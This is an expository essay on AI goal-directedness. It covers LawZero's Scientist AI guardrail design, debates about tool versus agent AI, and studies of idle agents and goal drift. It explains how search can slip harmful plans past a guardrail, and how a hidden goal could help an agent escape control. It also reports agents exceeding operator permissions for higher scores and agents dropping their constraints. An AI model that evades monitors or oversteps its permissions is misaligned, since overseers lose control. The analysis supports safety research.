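The second stage trains a neural network, the predictor, to estimate how likely a statement y is, given some context x. Its target is the Bayesian posterior

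Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where Dₙ is the set of n records and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing any records. The prior should be broad and could favour simpler explanations. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers depend only on the evidence and the prior, and not on what would happen as a result of giving them. An honest predictor can still be wrong, for instance because it has too little data.

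For hard questions, another component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help. To help decide whether a mathematical conjecture is true, for example, the Explainer might sketch a proof, and the predictor then estimates how likely each step is to be right. Fornasiere and colleagues require only the predictor to be neutral, so the Explainer may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments as long as the predictor assesses them neutrally.

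In the third stage, a scaffold (ordinary code around the model) decides what to release. It uses the predictor as a guardrail by asking how likely some specified harm H is if the answer goes out and if it doesn't. It then compares the two on a scale of log-odds:

Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold), where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)).

Q is the predictor's estimate. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer. With α at 0.5, an answer that raises the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 gives Δ = 0.69, so the scaffold withholds it. An answer that raises the risk from 30% to 40% gives Δ = 0.44, so the scaffold releases it. The same threshold can therefore block a small increase in the risk of a rare harm but allow a much larger increase in the risk of a likely one, so designers would have to consider the background risk when choosing it. The rule also assumes that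 withholding an answer is safe, which isn't true when the answer is a warning about a gas leak.

### Training that ignores consequences

Contextualization is meant to keep human goals out of the predictor, but training could still introduce new ones. Bengio argues in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that systems that learn by reinforcement come to behave as if they were pursuing whatever their training rewarded. LawZero's answer is consequence invariance, which means the effects of a model's deployed outputs never influence what it learns.

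Suppose the system forecasts whether a bank will fail, and depositors read the forecast. If training rewarded forecasts that came true, the system could learn to predict failure confidently, because the prediction would start a run. Consequence-invariant training scores the forecast only against a fixed set of records, so whether the bank later fails has no effect on the network that made the forecast.

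This rules out reinforcement learning on outcomes. Training for YouTube's recommender multiplied each adjustment by the amount of viewing that followed a suggestion, and the Scientist AI's training must not use any such factor. Developers also must not choose among saved versions of the system by how well their forecasts did after release. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) also excludes rewards for consequences that the system only anticipates, because a model that could foresee the bank run could learn from it without causing it.

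The predictor may still learn about consequences, including those of its own answers. It may learn that forecasts of failure cause bank runs, but its training can't favour a forecast for causing one. If the bank fails, the failure can enter the records for a later training run. This leaves an indirect loop, in which one version's forecasts may affect what the next version learns. Bengio and colleagues reply that this doesn't benefit any version, since each trains on records that already exist.

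Consequence invariance also has a mathematical definition, based on symmetry. In one example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and the probability of a step to the right equals the published prediction if that prediction is between 25% and 75%. Every prediction in that range is therefore accurate. A predictor with the goal of getting the marker to 5 could steer it there by predicting 75% whenever the marker is to the left of 5 and 25% whenever it is to the right, and its predictions would still be accurate.

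If nothing in the past distinguishes left from right, a consequence-invariant predictor must treat them as mirror images, so the chance it gives for a step right from 3 must equal the chance it gives for a step left from −3. The predictor that steers towards 5 fails because it gives a 75% chance for the first step and 25% for the second. However, a predictor that steers towards 0 passes, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and note that one can't easily check from a system's behaviour whether its training had the required symmetry.

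### Forecasts that make themselves true

The number line is an example of performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the thing it describes. Critics of earlier versions of the Scientist AI raised this problem as a basic difficulty. If the system makes predictions as though nobody will read them, they will be wrong whenever people act on them, but a system that takes its readers into account may be able to choose which future to bring about.

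Suppose a bank's depositors panic whenever the published chance of failure is above 50%. The bank fails 90% of the time after a panic and 10% of the time otherwise. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would then both be accurate, so the choice between them largely determines whether the bank survives.

The design takes this choice away from the predictor. During training, the predictor answers only conditional questions, such as how likely the bank is to fail if the published forecast is 10%. The scaffold then looks for a number q that agrees with its own effect:

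q = Q(failure | the published forecast is q).

Here it finds both 10% and 90%, and chooses between them using a written rule that people can inspect. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the answer that commits to the least about the future. Bengio and colleagues also allow the scaffold to choose the answer with less predicted harm, which would mean publishing 10%.

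Sometimes no forecast would be accurate once published. For example, the chance of failure might be 80% without a government rescue and 5% with one, and the government might step in only if the forecast is above 50%. Every forecast is then wrong, and the closest, 50%, is 30 points too low. The scaffold can publish the closest forecast or publish nothing.

This is a good answer to the charge that the predictor must either ignore its influence or exploit it. But a scaffold that publishes 10% so that the bank will survive is steering an outcome. The goal is now in the scaffold, where people can read and change it. The answer also depends on getting the conditional questions right, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. A system that has never published a forecast has no records of how people respond to its forecasts. Bengio and colleagues propose creating small artificial cases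 in which predictions affect outcomes and adding the results to the data.

### Why a dangerous predictor should be rare

Even when the target is honest, training only approximates it, and the approximation might happen to be dangerous. The main result of the July 2026 paper concerns how likely this is. In the paper, a predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it, even behind its guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a limit the designers set.

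The argument's premise is that serious harm takes many errors. To help an agent escape human control, for example, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger at each of many steps, and its false answers would have to be consistent with one another. Bengio compares this to playing the board game Go by moving at random. If only one move in a hundred is good enough at each turn, and a game takes about a hundred moves, the chance of finding a winning sequence of moves is about 10⁻²⁰⁰.

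Yet programs that learn Go by playing against themselves regularly find winning lines, because their training rewards winning. So the rarity of something harmful offers no protection if training leads towards it. Consequence invariance is supposed to prevent training from doing so.

The theorem puts the two ideas together. It sorts predictors into bands according to how far they are from the honest target, as measured by the training objective. Then, at every point in training,

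probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among randomly initialised networks. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the share is therefore at most C · R in every band, and so at most C · R overall. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. If C were a billion, the bound would be 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

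The argument therefore depends on whether R and C are small, and R depends on how the errors are related. Suppose a harm requires 100 particular errors, and one predictor in ten makes any given one of them.

| How the errors are related | Share of predictors that make all 100 |
|---|---|
| Each is independent of the others | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| They come in ten independent groups of ten, and a predictor makes all or none of each group | 10⁻¹⁰ |
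| After the first, each further error is 99% likely given the earlier ones | 3.7% |
| A single flaw causes all of them | 10% |

The chance of each error is the same in every row. Only the connection between the errors changes, and this raises the probability of the result from practically zero to one in ten.

The system's mistakes on different questions are probably connected to some degree, because a single network answers them all. The network is useful because what it learns about one case carries over to similar ones, but its mistakes carry over too. If it fails to see why one fraudulent email is harmful, it will probably miss others like it.

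Bengio and colleagues use similar arithmetic in an example about a mental-health chatbot. If harming 100 users takes 100 misjudged replies per user, and one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, then the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, assuming the errors are independent. They call the figure illustrative and note that the theorem doesn't assume independence, because R is the true share of dangerous predictors, however their errors are related. That is correct, but it means the theorem gives no reason to believe that R is small.

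The reason, argued separately, is that two predictors equally far from the honest target can differ in an enormous number of ways, and few of those differences would support one particular harmful plan. An appendix turns this into a formula in which the share of dangerous differences shrinks exponentially as the number of ways to differ grows. The formula rests on a weaker assumption than independence, but that assumption can still fail. Bengio and colleagues say that the protection could collapse if the harmful errors were a kind that many networks make and the training objective barely penalises.

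### A goal as the common cause

A goal is the most worrying flaw that could produce all 100 errors at once. A predictor whose goal was for an agent to escape would have a reason to make every one of them. The online discussion *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that predictors with goals may not be rare among good predictors, because the model that best predicts the data is likely to pursue goals, which is a more general method than using a collection of rules of thumb.

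Another participant objects that this imagines an agent trapped in a box and ordered to make predictions. In practice, developers fit a model to past observations and extend it to new ones, and no agent has to exist beforehand.

In the theorem's terms, the argument is that R may be large in the bands closest to the honest target. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the proposal protects against anything a randomly initialised network could do only by incredible luck, and that little evil can come from such a network. But that describes typical random networks, which predict badly. The few that happen to predict well must have a great deal of structure. The July paper acknowledges that the theorem requires the stronger claim that dangerous predictors are rare among those few.

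Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would still have to produce false answers, which the training objective penalises. The size of the penalty depends on how much weight each question gets in training. If a billion answers count equally, 100 false ones make up a ten-millionth of the total and might go unnoticed. The design therefore requires a minimum weight for questions about harm. The Explainer should also help, because it makes the system state reasons that the predictor must then judge consistently. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network might still contain beliefs that it can't put into words.

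### What the theorem assumes and what nobody has built

Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by searching among predictors of similar quality and finding many dangerous ones. Finding none wouldn't prove the claim, since they might have searched in the wrong places.

There is also a simpler argument for readers who doubt that C is small. With enough computing power, the predictor should approach the honest posterior, so a system that uses the predictor should become as safe as one that uses the posterior. This argument covers only the end of training and assumes that the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. It might not be, because small risks add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of a harm by 0.01, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would allow each one, but together they could raise the log-odds by 10, which multiplies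 the odds by about 22,000.

The argument also assumes that nobody has rigged the prior or the data, and that the data contain enough information to recognise the harm. It does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, questions designed to trick the system, or groups of predictors that interact. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's press release for the paper, lists misuse and one-off honest mistakes among the limits, and describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

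Much of the system exists only as a specification. The July paper lists what contextualization must do but gives no finished algorithm. The full design starts from a random network, although the team could first test the method on an existing language model. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that early versions would probably not meet the mathematical conditions, but he expected even a rough version to be a useful guardrail. The Scientist AI is therefore weaker evidence about existing systems than the backup job. It shows that researchers can describe a capable system without goals in some detail, and it gives reasons to think one could be trained.

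### Checking every action with nobody watching

*AI Safety* (2026) describes how such a predictor might work. When an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, and how uncertain they are, before the patch goes live. It could do the same before every important action by thousands of agents, day and night, without a person taking part. The predictor would run with as little human intervention as the backup job, but it wouldn't be self-starting, because the scaffold sends it each question.

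To apply the blocking test, suppose that the operators ignore a warning and install the patch anyway. A checker with the goal of preventing damage might exaggerate the next risk so that people took it seriously, or hint that something worse was coming. A predictor that worked as intended would answer the next question exactly as it would have if they had heeded the warning. It would be highly autonomous and have no goal, as its designers intended.

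The predictor and the rule that blocks actions together form a guardrail, which is a different system from the predictor alone. Bengio and colleagues describe the guardrail as intentionally sensitive to consequences. Anyone who knows which harm it guards against can predict which actions it will block, so it is slightly goal-directed, like a thermostat. It can only allow or block an action, and can't look for other ways to prevent the harm.

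The guardrail also affects the autonomy of the agent it checks. If it blocks 2% of actions and a person has to decide what happens after each refusal, an agent that takes 1,000 actions needs 20 human decisions. A stricter threshold means more refusals, so an operator might be tempted to relax it just to reduce the work. The design allows an automatic fallback instead of a human decision, which would keep the agent unsupervised but might stop it from finishing its task.

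*AI Safety* recommends combining the predictor with other checks that are partly independent of it. Two guardrails that share a flaw will both miss an attack that exploits it, but a different kind of check might catch it.

### A part without goals inside an agent that has them

Bengio and colleagues state that a system can be agentic even if the predictor inside it is not. Turning a predictor into an agent takes little code, as it did with the network that graded chess moves. A program could list several possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a user's goal, and carry out the one with the highest probability. The whole system could then pursue that goal with all the skill the predictor's knowledge allows, although the predictor itself has no goals.

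Critics argue that this removes much of the benefit. Someone who asks an honest predictor which plan is most likely to cure cancer may get a plan that involves building a powerful agent, because that might be the most effective way. A predictor without a goal of gaining power could still give this answer, because it only has to report truthfully that power would help. If the scaffold then carries out the best-rated plan, the complete system will seek power.

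LawZero replies that the goal and the limits on pursuing it would be written in code that people can audit, and that the guardrail would reject plans likely to cause harm. A scaffold's stated goal is easier to inspect than whatever a trained network has learned. But people can read "cure cancer" in the code without foreseeing which steps the search will select, so safety depends heavily on the guardrail.

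A search can also find the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose that the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand. If an agent proposes a single harmful plan, it gets through 0.1% of the time. If the agent tries a thousand variations, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%.

Independence worked in favour of safety when a harm needed every error to occur. Here one error is enough, so it works against it.

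Bengio accepts that an agent which learns separately to defeat a guardrail will eventually find a way past it. The plan is therefore for developers to train one network both to choose actions and to estimate harm, and to train it not to exploit cases where its harm estimates are uncertain. Bengio says the mathematics of the predictor extends to such an agent, but the July theorem doesn't cover it.

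This agent matters commercially because companies want systems that act. In his summary of the interview, host Rob Wiblin reports the complaint that the Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. A version competitive with the leading models would cost billions of dollars. A guardrail should be cheaper, since Bengio expects predicting harm to take less computing power than acting. But he also warns that a clever agent could defeat a less capable monitor, which limits the savings.

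Another objection is that a system without goals will be worse at science. Observations alone often can't settle what causes what, so researchers do experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that if two theories explain all past data equally well, the Scientist AI will average their predictions. It has no drive to find out which is right. It could still learn about causes from the records of past experiments. For new ones, a scaffold could query it about which experiment would best separate the two theories, run that experiment and add the result to the data for the next training run. The scaffold would then be working towards a goal, settling the question, and could do so for weeks without supervision, but the predictor inside it would still have no preference about the answer.

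## Whether long unattended work requires or produces goals

The scaffold around the Scientist AI could work for weeks on a scientific question, but only by steering towards an answer. Some AI safety researchers expect nearly all long unattended work to require similar steering. They argue that such work is impossible without a goal, that training a system for it gives the system a goal, and that customers prefer systems that pursue goals. If they are right, a useful system can't have much autonomy without also being goal-directed, even though the two concepts are distinct.

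### Why errors compound

Suppose that a task takes 500 steps, that each step has a 1% chance of an error that ruins the whole task, and that nobody corrects errors. The chance of success is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.7%.

At this error rate, even a task of 69 steps fails half the time.

If an AI system has a 1% chance of making a ruinous error at each step of a 500-step task, it gets each block of 50 steps right 61% of the time. If a person checks every block, spots every bad one and has the system redo it, the task always gets finished, after about 17 checks on average. Without that person, the system has to check its own work. If it catches and repairs 90% of its errors, the rate of ruinous errors falls to 0.1% per step, and the chance of finishing the task correctly is 61%. If it repairs 99% of them, the chance is 95%.

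To notice and repair errors, a system must use feedback to steer towards a target, as a homing torpedo does. For a coding agent, the target may be a program that passes its tests. A system that works this way is goal-directed. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* likewise lists sustaining coherent objectives under changing conditions as a requirement for long-term autonomous behaviour.

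Keeping a goal and working out each response as the need arises takes far less work than writing a plan detailed enough to replace the goal. If events can go one of two ways at 20 points in a task, a plan that covers every case has 2²⁰ branches, or about a million. Things also happen during real work that nobody thought to put in the plan.

Proponents of this argument conclude that succeeding at long tasks and wanting things are almost the same property. Here, a system "wants" an outcome if it keeps returning to that outcome whatever gets in its way. Some people object to the word, as in the title of Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), but here it describes only behaviour.

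### Long work that needs no target

The calculation assumes that one error ruins the whole task. In work made of independent pieces, such as WikiCrow's gene articles, an error ruins only one piece. If a program writes 500 articles and each has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all 500 succeed is still 0.7%, but on average 495 of them do. The program can run to the end without correcting its errors.

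The argument also fails if errors are rare enough. If one step in 100,000 causes an error that ruins the task, a 500-step task succeeds 99.5% of the time without any correction. The backup job is this reliable, but only because it runs the same commands on the same disks every night.

Correcting some errors requires only a very local target, such as an intact copy of a file. A program can detect a damaged copy by its checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents, and a simple rule can then trigger another copy. That rule is about as goal-directed as a thermostat. A long process could contain thousands of such rules without any part tracking the final result, as long as its designers knew which errors to expect.

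Design work may be another partial exception. Someone who designs a rocket on paper faces fewer surprises than someone who manages its construction and has to respond to late deliveries and failed tests. But the designer still has to search for a design that meets the specification, much as Stockfish searches for a winning move.

The argument still applies to a substantial range of work. When a task has a long chain of dependent steps and unforeseen problems arise, something has to keep adjusting the work toward the intended result. Examples include managing a building project, running a company, and much of the programming that people now give to agents.

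### Whether the goal belongs to the model

A system can steer toward a goal X even if the model inside it doesn't have that goal. Ordinary code, like the scaffold around the Scientist AI, could prompt a language model at every step for the action that would best achieve X, given everything that has gone wrong so far. If the user then replaced X with Y in the prompt, the same model would propose actions for Y and do nothing to defend X. Critics of the compounding-error argument consider the difference between a goal in the prompt and a goal in the model crucial, because the usual warnings about dangerous AI concern goals that people cannot control or test for.

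Defenders answer that such a system still has goals, and that whether people can control those goals is a separate question. They are right under the definition of goal-directedness used here, because a goal that predicts a system's behaviour does so regardless of who set it. But the critics' example shows that long unattended work may require a goal only while the work lasts, and only in the whole system, not in the model.

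An agent's goal can also cover less time than the whole project. A person could decide each morning what the agent should do, and the agent could plan only that day's work. One decision a day is very light supervision. The agent would be highly goal-directed for that day, which is long enough to do serious damage, but it would have no aims for the following month.

A more abstract argument tries to derive goals from intelligence alone. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* reconstructs it as the claim that a system with any preferences will waste resources unless it gives outcomes consistent numerical values and maximises the expected total. For instance, a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little for each exchange and end up with the item it started with. Very intelligent systems should therefore behave as if they had a utility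 function, which seems close to pursuing goals.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah argues that proving a system maximises some utility function doesn't show that it steers the world towards any outcome, because some utility function fits any behaviour, even that of a mouse that always turns left. AI Impacts replies that consistency still pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour. That seems plausible for a system that already has preferences about outcomes, since acting inconsistently would make it worse at achieving them. This pressure could make such preferences more definite, but it is hard to see how it would create them in a system that had none.

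### Training on long tasks

Even if long tasks don't require a model to have a goal, training on them might give it one. When developers reward only the final result, training reinforces whatever the model did to reach it. Over many different tasks, this favours abilities that help with all of them, such as comparing plans by their consequences, looking further ahead and changing course when circumstances change.

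On this account, goal-directedness is a set of abilities that training has to develop, and it doesn't come automatically with intelligence. A model trained only to answer questions might answer ones that no human can, yet have few of these abilities. The human visual system also does sophisticated work without pursuing goals. Training in open-ended environments is more likely to produce goal-directedness, especially if the model has to compete with others that adapt to it.

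*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, says that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. In several tests in 2026, agents working unattended went beyond what their operators had permitted in pursuit of higher scores.

Training may instil a different goal from the one the developers intended. Humans evolved desires for things like good food, warmth and admiring friends because, in the ancestral environment, satisfying them usually led to more descendants. People's use of contraception shows that they were not pursuing descendants as such. Similarly, a model rewarded in training for finishing projects might acquire some other goal that usually went along with finishing them, such as getting high ratings or plentiful resources.

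One reply is that the length of training episodes limits how far ahead an AI's goals extend. Most reinforcement learning takes place in episodes, and nothing that happens after an episode ends affects the reward. To train an AI chief executive on outcomes, developers would have to let it run a great many companies for years each. They might instead have a person rate each hour of its work. A six-month project contains about 1,000 working hours, so this would give about 1,000 training signals instead of the single one from the project's outcome.

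An agent trained on hourly ratings would learn to do what looks promising to its rater. It might miss good moves that look odd at first, but training would give it less reason to pursue a six-month outcome by any available means. LawZero's consequence invariance goes further by keeping the effects of deployed outputs out of training altogether. Training on short episodes may still produce long-term goals, because goals can generalise to longer timescales. Humans, for example, evolved in small groups with immediate concerns, but some now plan centuries ahead.

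Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, doubts that training produces the kind of drive that evolution did. In *The Resource Frame*, he says current systems have "responsive agency", meaning they apply intelligence to a task when someone prompts them or gives them a role. Training optimised them for performing tasks, not for surviving on their own. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, develops the same point with the example of a moth with a deceptive wing pattern. The moth does not know it is deceiving anyone, but its genes spread if the deception works. A deployed language model's future does not depend in this way on whether it deceives its users.

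Drexler's argument is a good reason not to expect a survival instinct in every AI system. It is a weaker reason not to expect goals that training on tasks could produce directly. A model that had learned to finish tasks might avoid being interrupted because interruption would keep it from finishing them, even if survival had never affected its training.

### Tool AI and the demand for agents

People might also build goal-directed, autonomous systems simply because they want them. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI should normally be a tool. The proposal, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses Google Maps as its main example. Google Maps scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to accept or reject it. The software has no goal that it could advance by tricking the driver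 into accepting.

In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the existing data. The tool then presents its calculation to a person, while the agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate calculation from execution, they can leave out the execution. Most software already worked as a tool, so Karnofsky thought tools should be the default picture of advanced AI.

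Karnofsky anticipated the objection that a tool needs to act to collect data. He replied that the tool could recommend what to collect, and people could gradually stop reviewing the kinds of request that had proved safe. He was proposing to raise a system's autonomy step by step without giving it an overarching goal. He also considered the worry that people would build agents to gain power over rivals. He argued that anyone that reckless would ignore safety theory too, so the right response would be security measures to stop them.

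Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that agents will win on both usefulness and intelligence. The case for usefulness starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how far one slow part limits the speed of a whole process. If a person takes up a fraction h of the time for each decision, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

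1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If a person's work takes up half the time in a process, making the machine 100 times faster makes the whole process only 1.98 times faster, and no improvement to the machine can more than double the original speed. The owner therefore gains more from removing the person as the machine gets faster.

The person may also stop contributing. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. Later, players let the engines do most of the playing. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

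The argument from intelligence is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a material breaks above some temperature between 1 and 1,000 degrees, and each test shows whether it survives at one temperature. A system that chooses its tests can halve the range each time and find the threshold in ten tests. A system that receives results for random temperatures needs about 1,500 on average before it has seen the temperatures just below and just above the threshold. Gwern finds the same advantage in many kinds of choices, from which parts of an image a network examines closely to which experiments a scientist runs.

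Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent must do at least as well as the best tool, because an agent can always choose not to act, in which case it is a tool. As Gwern acknowledges, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof also concerns only performance, so it doesn't show that an agent will refrain from acting when its owner would want it to.

These arguments support different properties. The argument from speed is a reason to remove the person, which raises autonomy. Removing the person also raises goal-directedness if the person was choosing which recommendations to follow and code now chooses, as with the program that graded chess moves. The argument from learning favours a system that chooses actions that provide information, even if a person approves every test. But finding the temperature at which a material breaks is a goal within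 a task, and a scaffold could pursue it by querying a predictor that has no goals.

A related reply is that people will build agents, but most of the agents' intelligence will probably come from learning to predict fixed data. An agent could then be a very capable predictor without goals plus a much smaller part that acts. Drexler proposes dividing the work more widely. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he argues that existing AI systems are a better guide to advanced AI than ideas about human minds. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of his longer report on the subject describes a hypothetical future Google Translate that handles hundreds of languages and their most complicated puns better than any human, but is still a translation app.

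According to Bayesian Investor, Drexler would build broad systems from many such components, each with a goal limited to its own output. This answers the argument that great ability requires broad goals. But errors can still compound when one component depends on another. If a translation service, a legal service and a payment service must work together to complete the purchase of a foreign company, someone or something has to detect when the deal is going wrong and redirect them. If a person does this, the combined system is less autonomous, and if software does it, the combined system has a goal that none of the components has.

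Gwern's forecast of what people would choose to build has held up well. Companies now sell agents on a large scale, and *If Anyone Builds It* gives the same explanation as Gwern, that users want them. This shows that demand increases both autonomy and goal-directedness, though developers might still be able to separate them if they had a reason to.

### Agents with nothing to do

If running unattended for a long time produces goals, an agent without a task should acquire some. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Whenever a model finished a response, a loop called it again with its last output as input. The agents could store notes and message a human operator, who replied but normally didn't start conversations. They could not run code or act outside the system. Each model had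 three runs of ten cycles.

The prompt told the agents that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Szeider sorted the results into three kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out projects | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Experimenting on their own thinking | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Philosophising about their own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

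In one of the projects, o3 decided to build a body of knowledge and began with ant colonies. Ants mark good routes with scent, and programmers have copied this method to find short paths through networks. o3 proposed adding a "negative" scent to mark bad routes, worked out the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. Since it couldn't run the program, it traced its steps in text, found four bugs and planned to fix them.

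In one self-experiment, Gemini predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. It read its own notes instead, concluded that it could not predict individual actions, and decided to predict broader categories of action. One Opus agent began with the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has been replaced. After the operator mentioned being mortal, the agent ended by reflecting that their exchange was finite.

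The o3 project has some marks of goal-directedness. Its steps build on each other over ten cycles, and the agent looked for errors that would have defeated its purpose. Someone who knew about the project in cycle 5 could have predicted much of what followed. Nobody assigned the project, so it goes beyond the kind of goal that PaperQA pursues within a task.

There are also reasons for caution. The prompt called the agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to proactively choose what to explore, which is close to giving it a task. The loop also restarted the agents, so they were not self-starting in any strong sense. Someone who had read the prompt and knew how these models usually write could have guessed that GPT-5 would produce plans and deliverables and that Opus would produce philosophy. Szeider attributes the patterns mainly to the models' training text.

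The differences between models are probably real. If every run had fallen into one of the three categories at random with equal probability, three or more of the six models would have shown the same pattern in all their own runs only about 2% of the time. But Szeider set the randomness of the models' responses at or near zero where the settings allowed, so runs of the same model were less likely to differ. A consistent style may also be only a habit in Dung's sense, not a goal.

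Blocking the outcome would help to distinguish an agent with a persistent goal from one that is continuing a text about a research project. An experimenter could delete the notes on the ant project halfway through, or have the operator announce that someone else had already published the idea. An agent that cared about the result might reconstruct its notes or try to improve on the published version, while one that was continuing a text might begin another project. Szeider reports that agents of the project type moved to new subjects when they had exhausted one, and that no agent in any run asked for more abilities or tried to continue beyond its session. These observations fit continuing a text better than they fit a persistent goal, although the agents had only ten cycles and few means of resisting anything.

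The agents also differed in how often they messaged the operator. Claude Sonnet 4 sent an average of 8.3 messages per run, and o3 sent 0.7. The models that most often carried out projects were among those that sent the fewest messages. With only six models, this could easily be a coincidence. The operator's answers also sometimes changed an agent's direction, so the number of messages was not independent of what the agents did.

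### Losing a goal during a long run

Agents can also start with a goal and lose it. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this goal drift and describe testing for it in a simulated investment fund. They prompted a language model to manage the fund with a single goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The two goals required buying different shares. Each step represented three months, and the agent traded shares without human approval.

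The researchers then used emails from investors and news about successful competitors to pressure the agent toward the other goal, but never ordered it to switch. They measured drift as the share of available money the agent invested in line with its goal without pressure, minus the share it invested that way under pressure. An agent that invested 80% in line with its goal without pressure and 60% under pressure would score 0.2.

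When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 steps, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A stronger prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", significantly reduced drift for all four models. The most effective messages appealed to the agent's helpfulness, honesty or concern about harm, qualities that developers deliberately train.

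In a harder test, the prompt told the agent to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to its main goal of reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed this even after 64 steps of profit-seeking. In 240 runs, it never bought shares against its main goal, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few that it should have sold. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. All the models were more likely to hold on to the wrong shares than to buy more of them.

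To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one long message that repeated a single word fragment. The original instructions were then just as far back in the conversation, but most of the agents drifted much less. When the researchers instead kept the user's messages and replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift rose with the number of random replies. Models therefore probably drift because they copy the pattern of their past behaviour, although the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. Such an agent resembles a system that runs on habit more than one that weighs outcomes.

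Drift is direct evidence that autonomy and goal-directedness can vary separately. Nobody intervened in these simulations, and the agents traded as independently at the end as at the start, while their assigned goal predicted their trades less and less well. But drift can mean either that another goal has replaced the assigned one or that goal-directedness has weakened. An agent that consistently pursues profit after being told to reduce emissions is as goal-directed as before, but has the wrong goal. If it instead buys low-emission shares while keeping the polluting ones, it is less goal-directed, because neither goal predicts everything it does. At the end of the hardest runs, GPT-4o mini usually stated a goal that matched the competing one, which suggests replacement. Claude 3.5 Haiku began buying the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones, which looks more like weakening.

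### Drift in newer models

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used a score that shows the state of the fund at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares) / total money.

A fund with 60% in the right shares and 40% in the wrong ones scores 0.4. The newer models barely drifted over 30 steps when they had a strong prompt and faced the original kind of pressure.

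The newer models did worse when they took over from a weaker agent. GPT-4o mini ran the fund for 30 steps and drifted from its goal, then a newer model continued from the same record for ten more. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved the fund even further from the goal. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but often failed to restore the fund. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a version of the test with a temporary goal lasting 32 steps. The others put new money into the right shares but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

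Inherited drift matters for long unattended work because agents increasingly pass tasks to one another. A supervisor who reads the record at the handover might notice the drift, but a second agent may imitate it. Agents on long runs can also lose instructions when software condenses their history to save space. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites a study of how safety constraints disappear this way.

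In some settings, drift is also more likely in one direction than another. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents a constraint and then exposed them to pressure against it. The agents were much more likely to break a constraint that conflicted with values such as security and privacy than one that supported them. Forgetting alone would not produce this difference. Training seems to have left the models with preferences that compete with their instructions and affect what they do when the instructions' influence weakens.

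The improvement between the two trading studies supports part of the argument that long tasks require goals. As developers made models that can do longer tasks, the models also got better at keeping an assigned goal under direct pressure. This is a correlation, and the stronger prompt in the later study may account for some of the improvement. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the results don't show how well the agents of late 2026 keep a goal over days of work.

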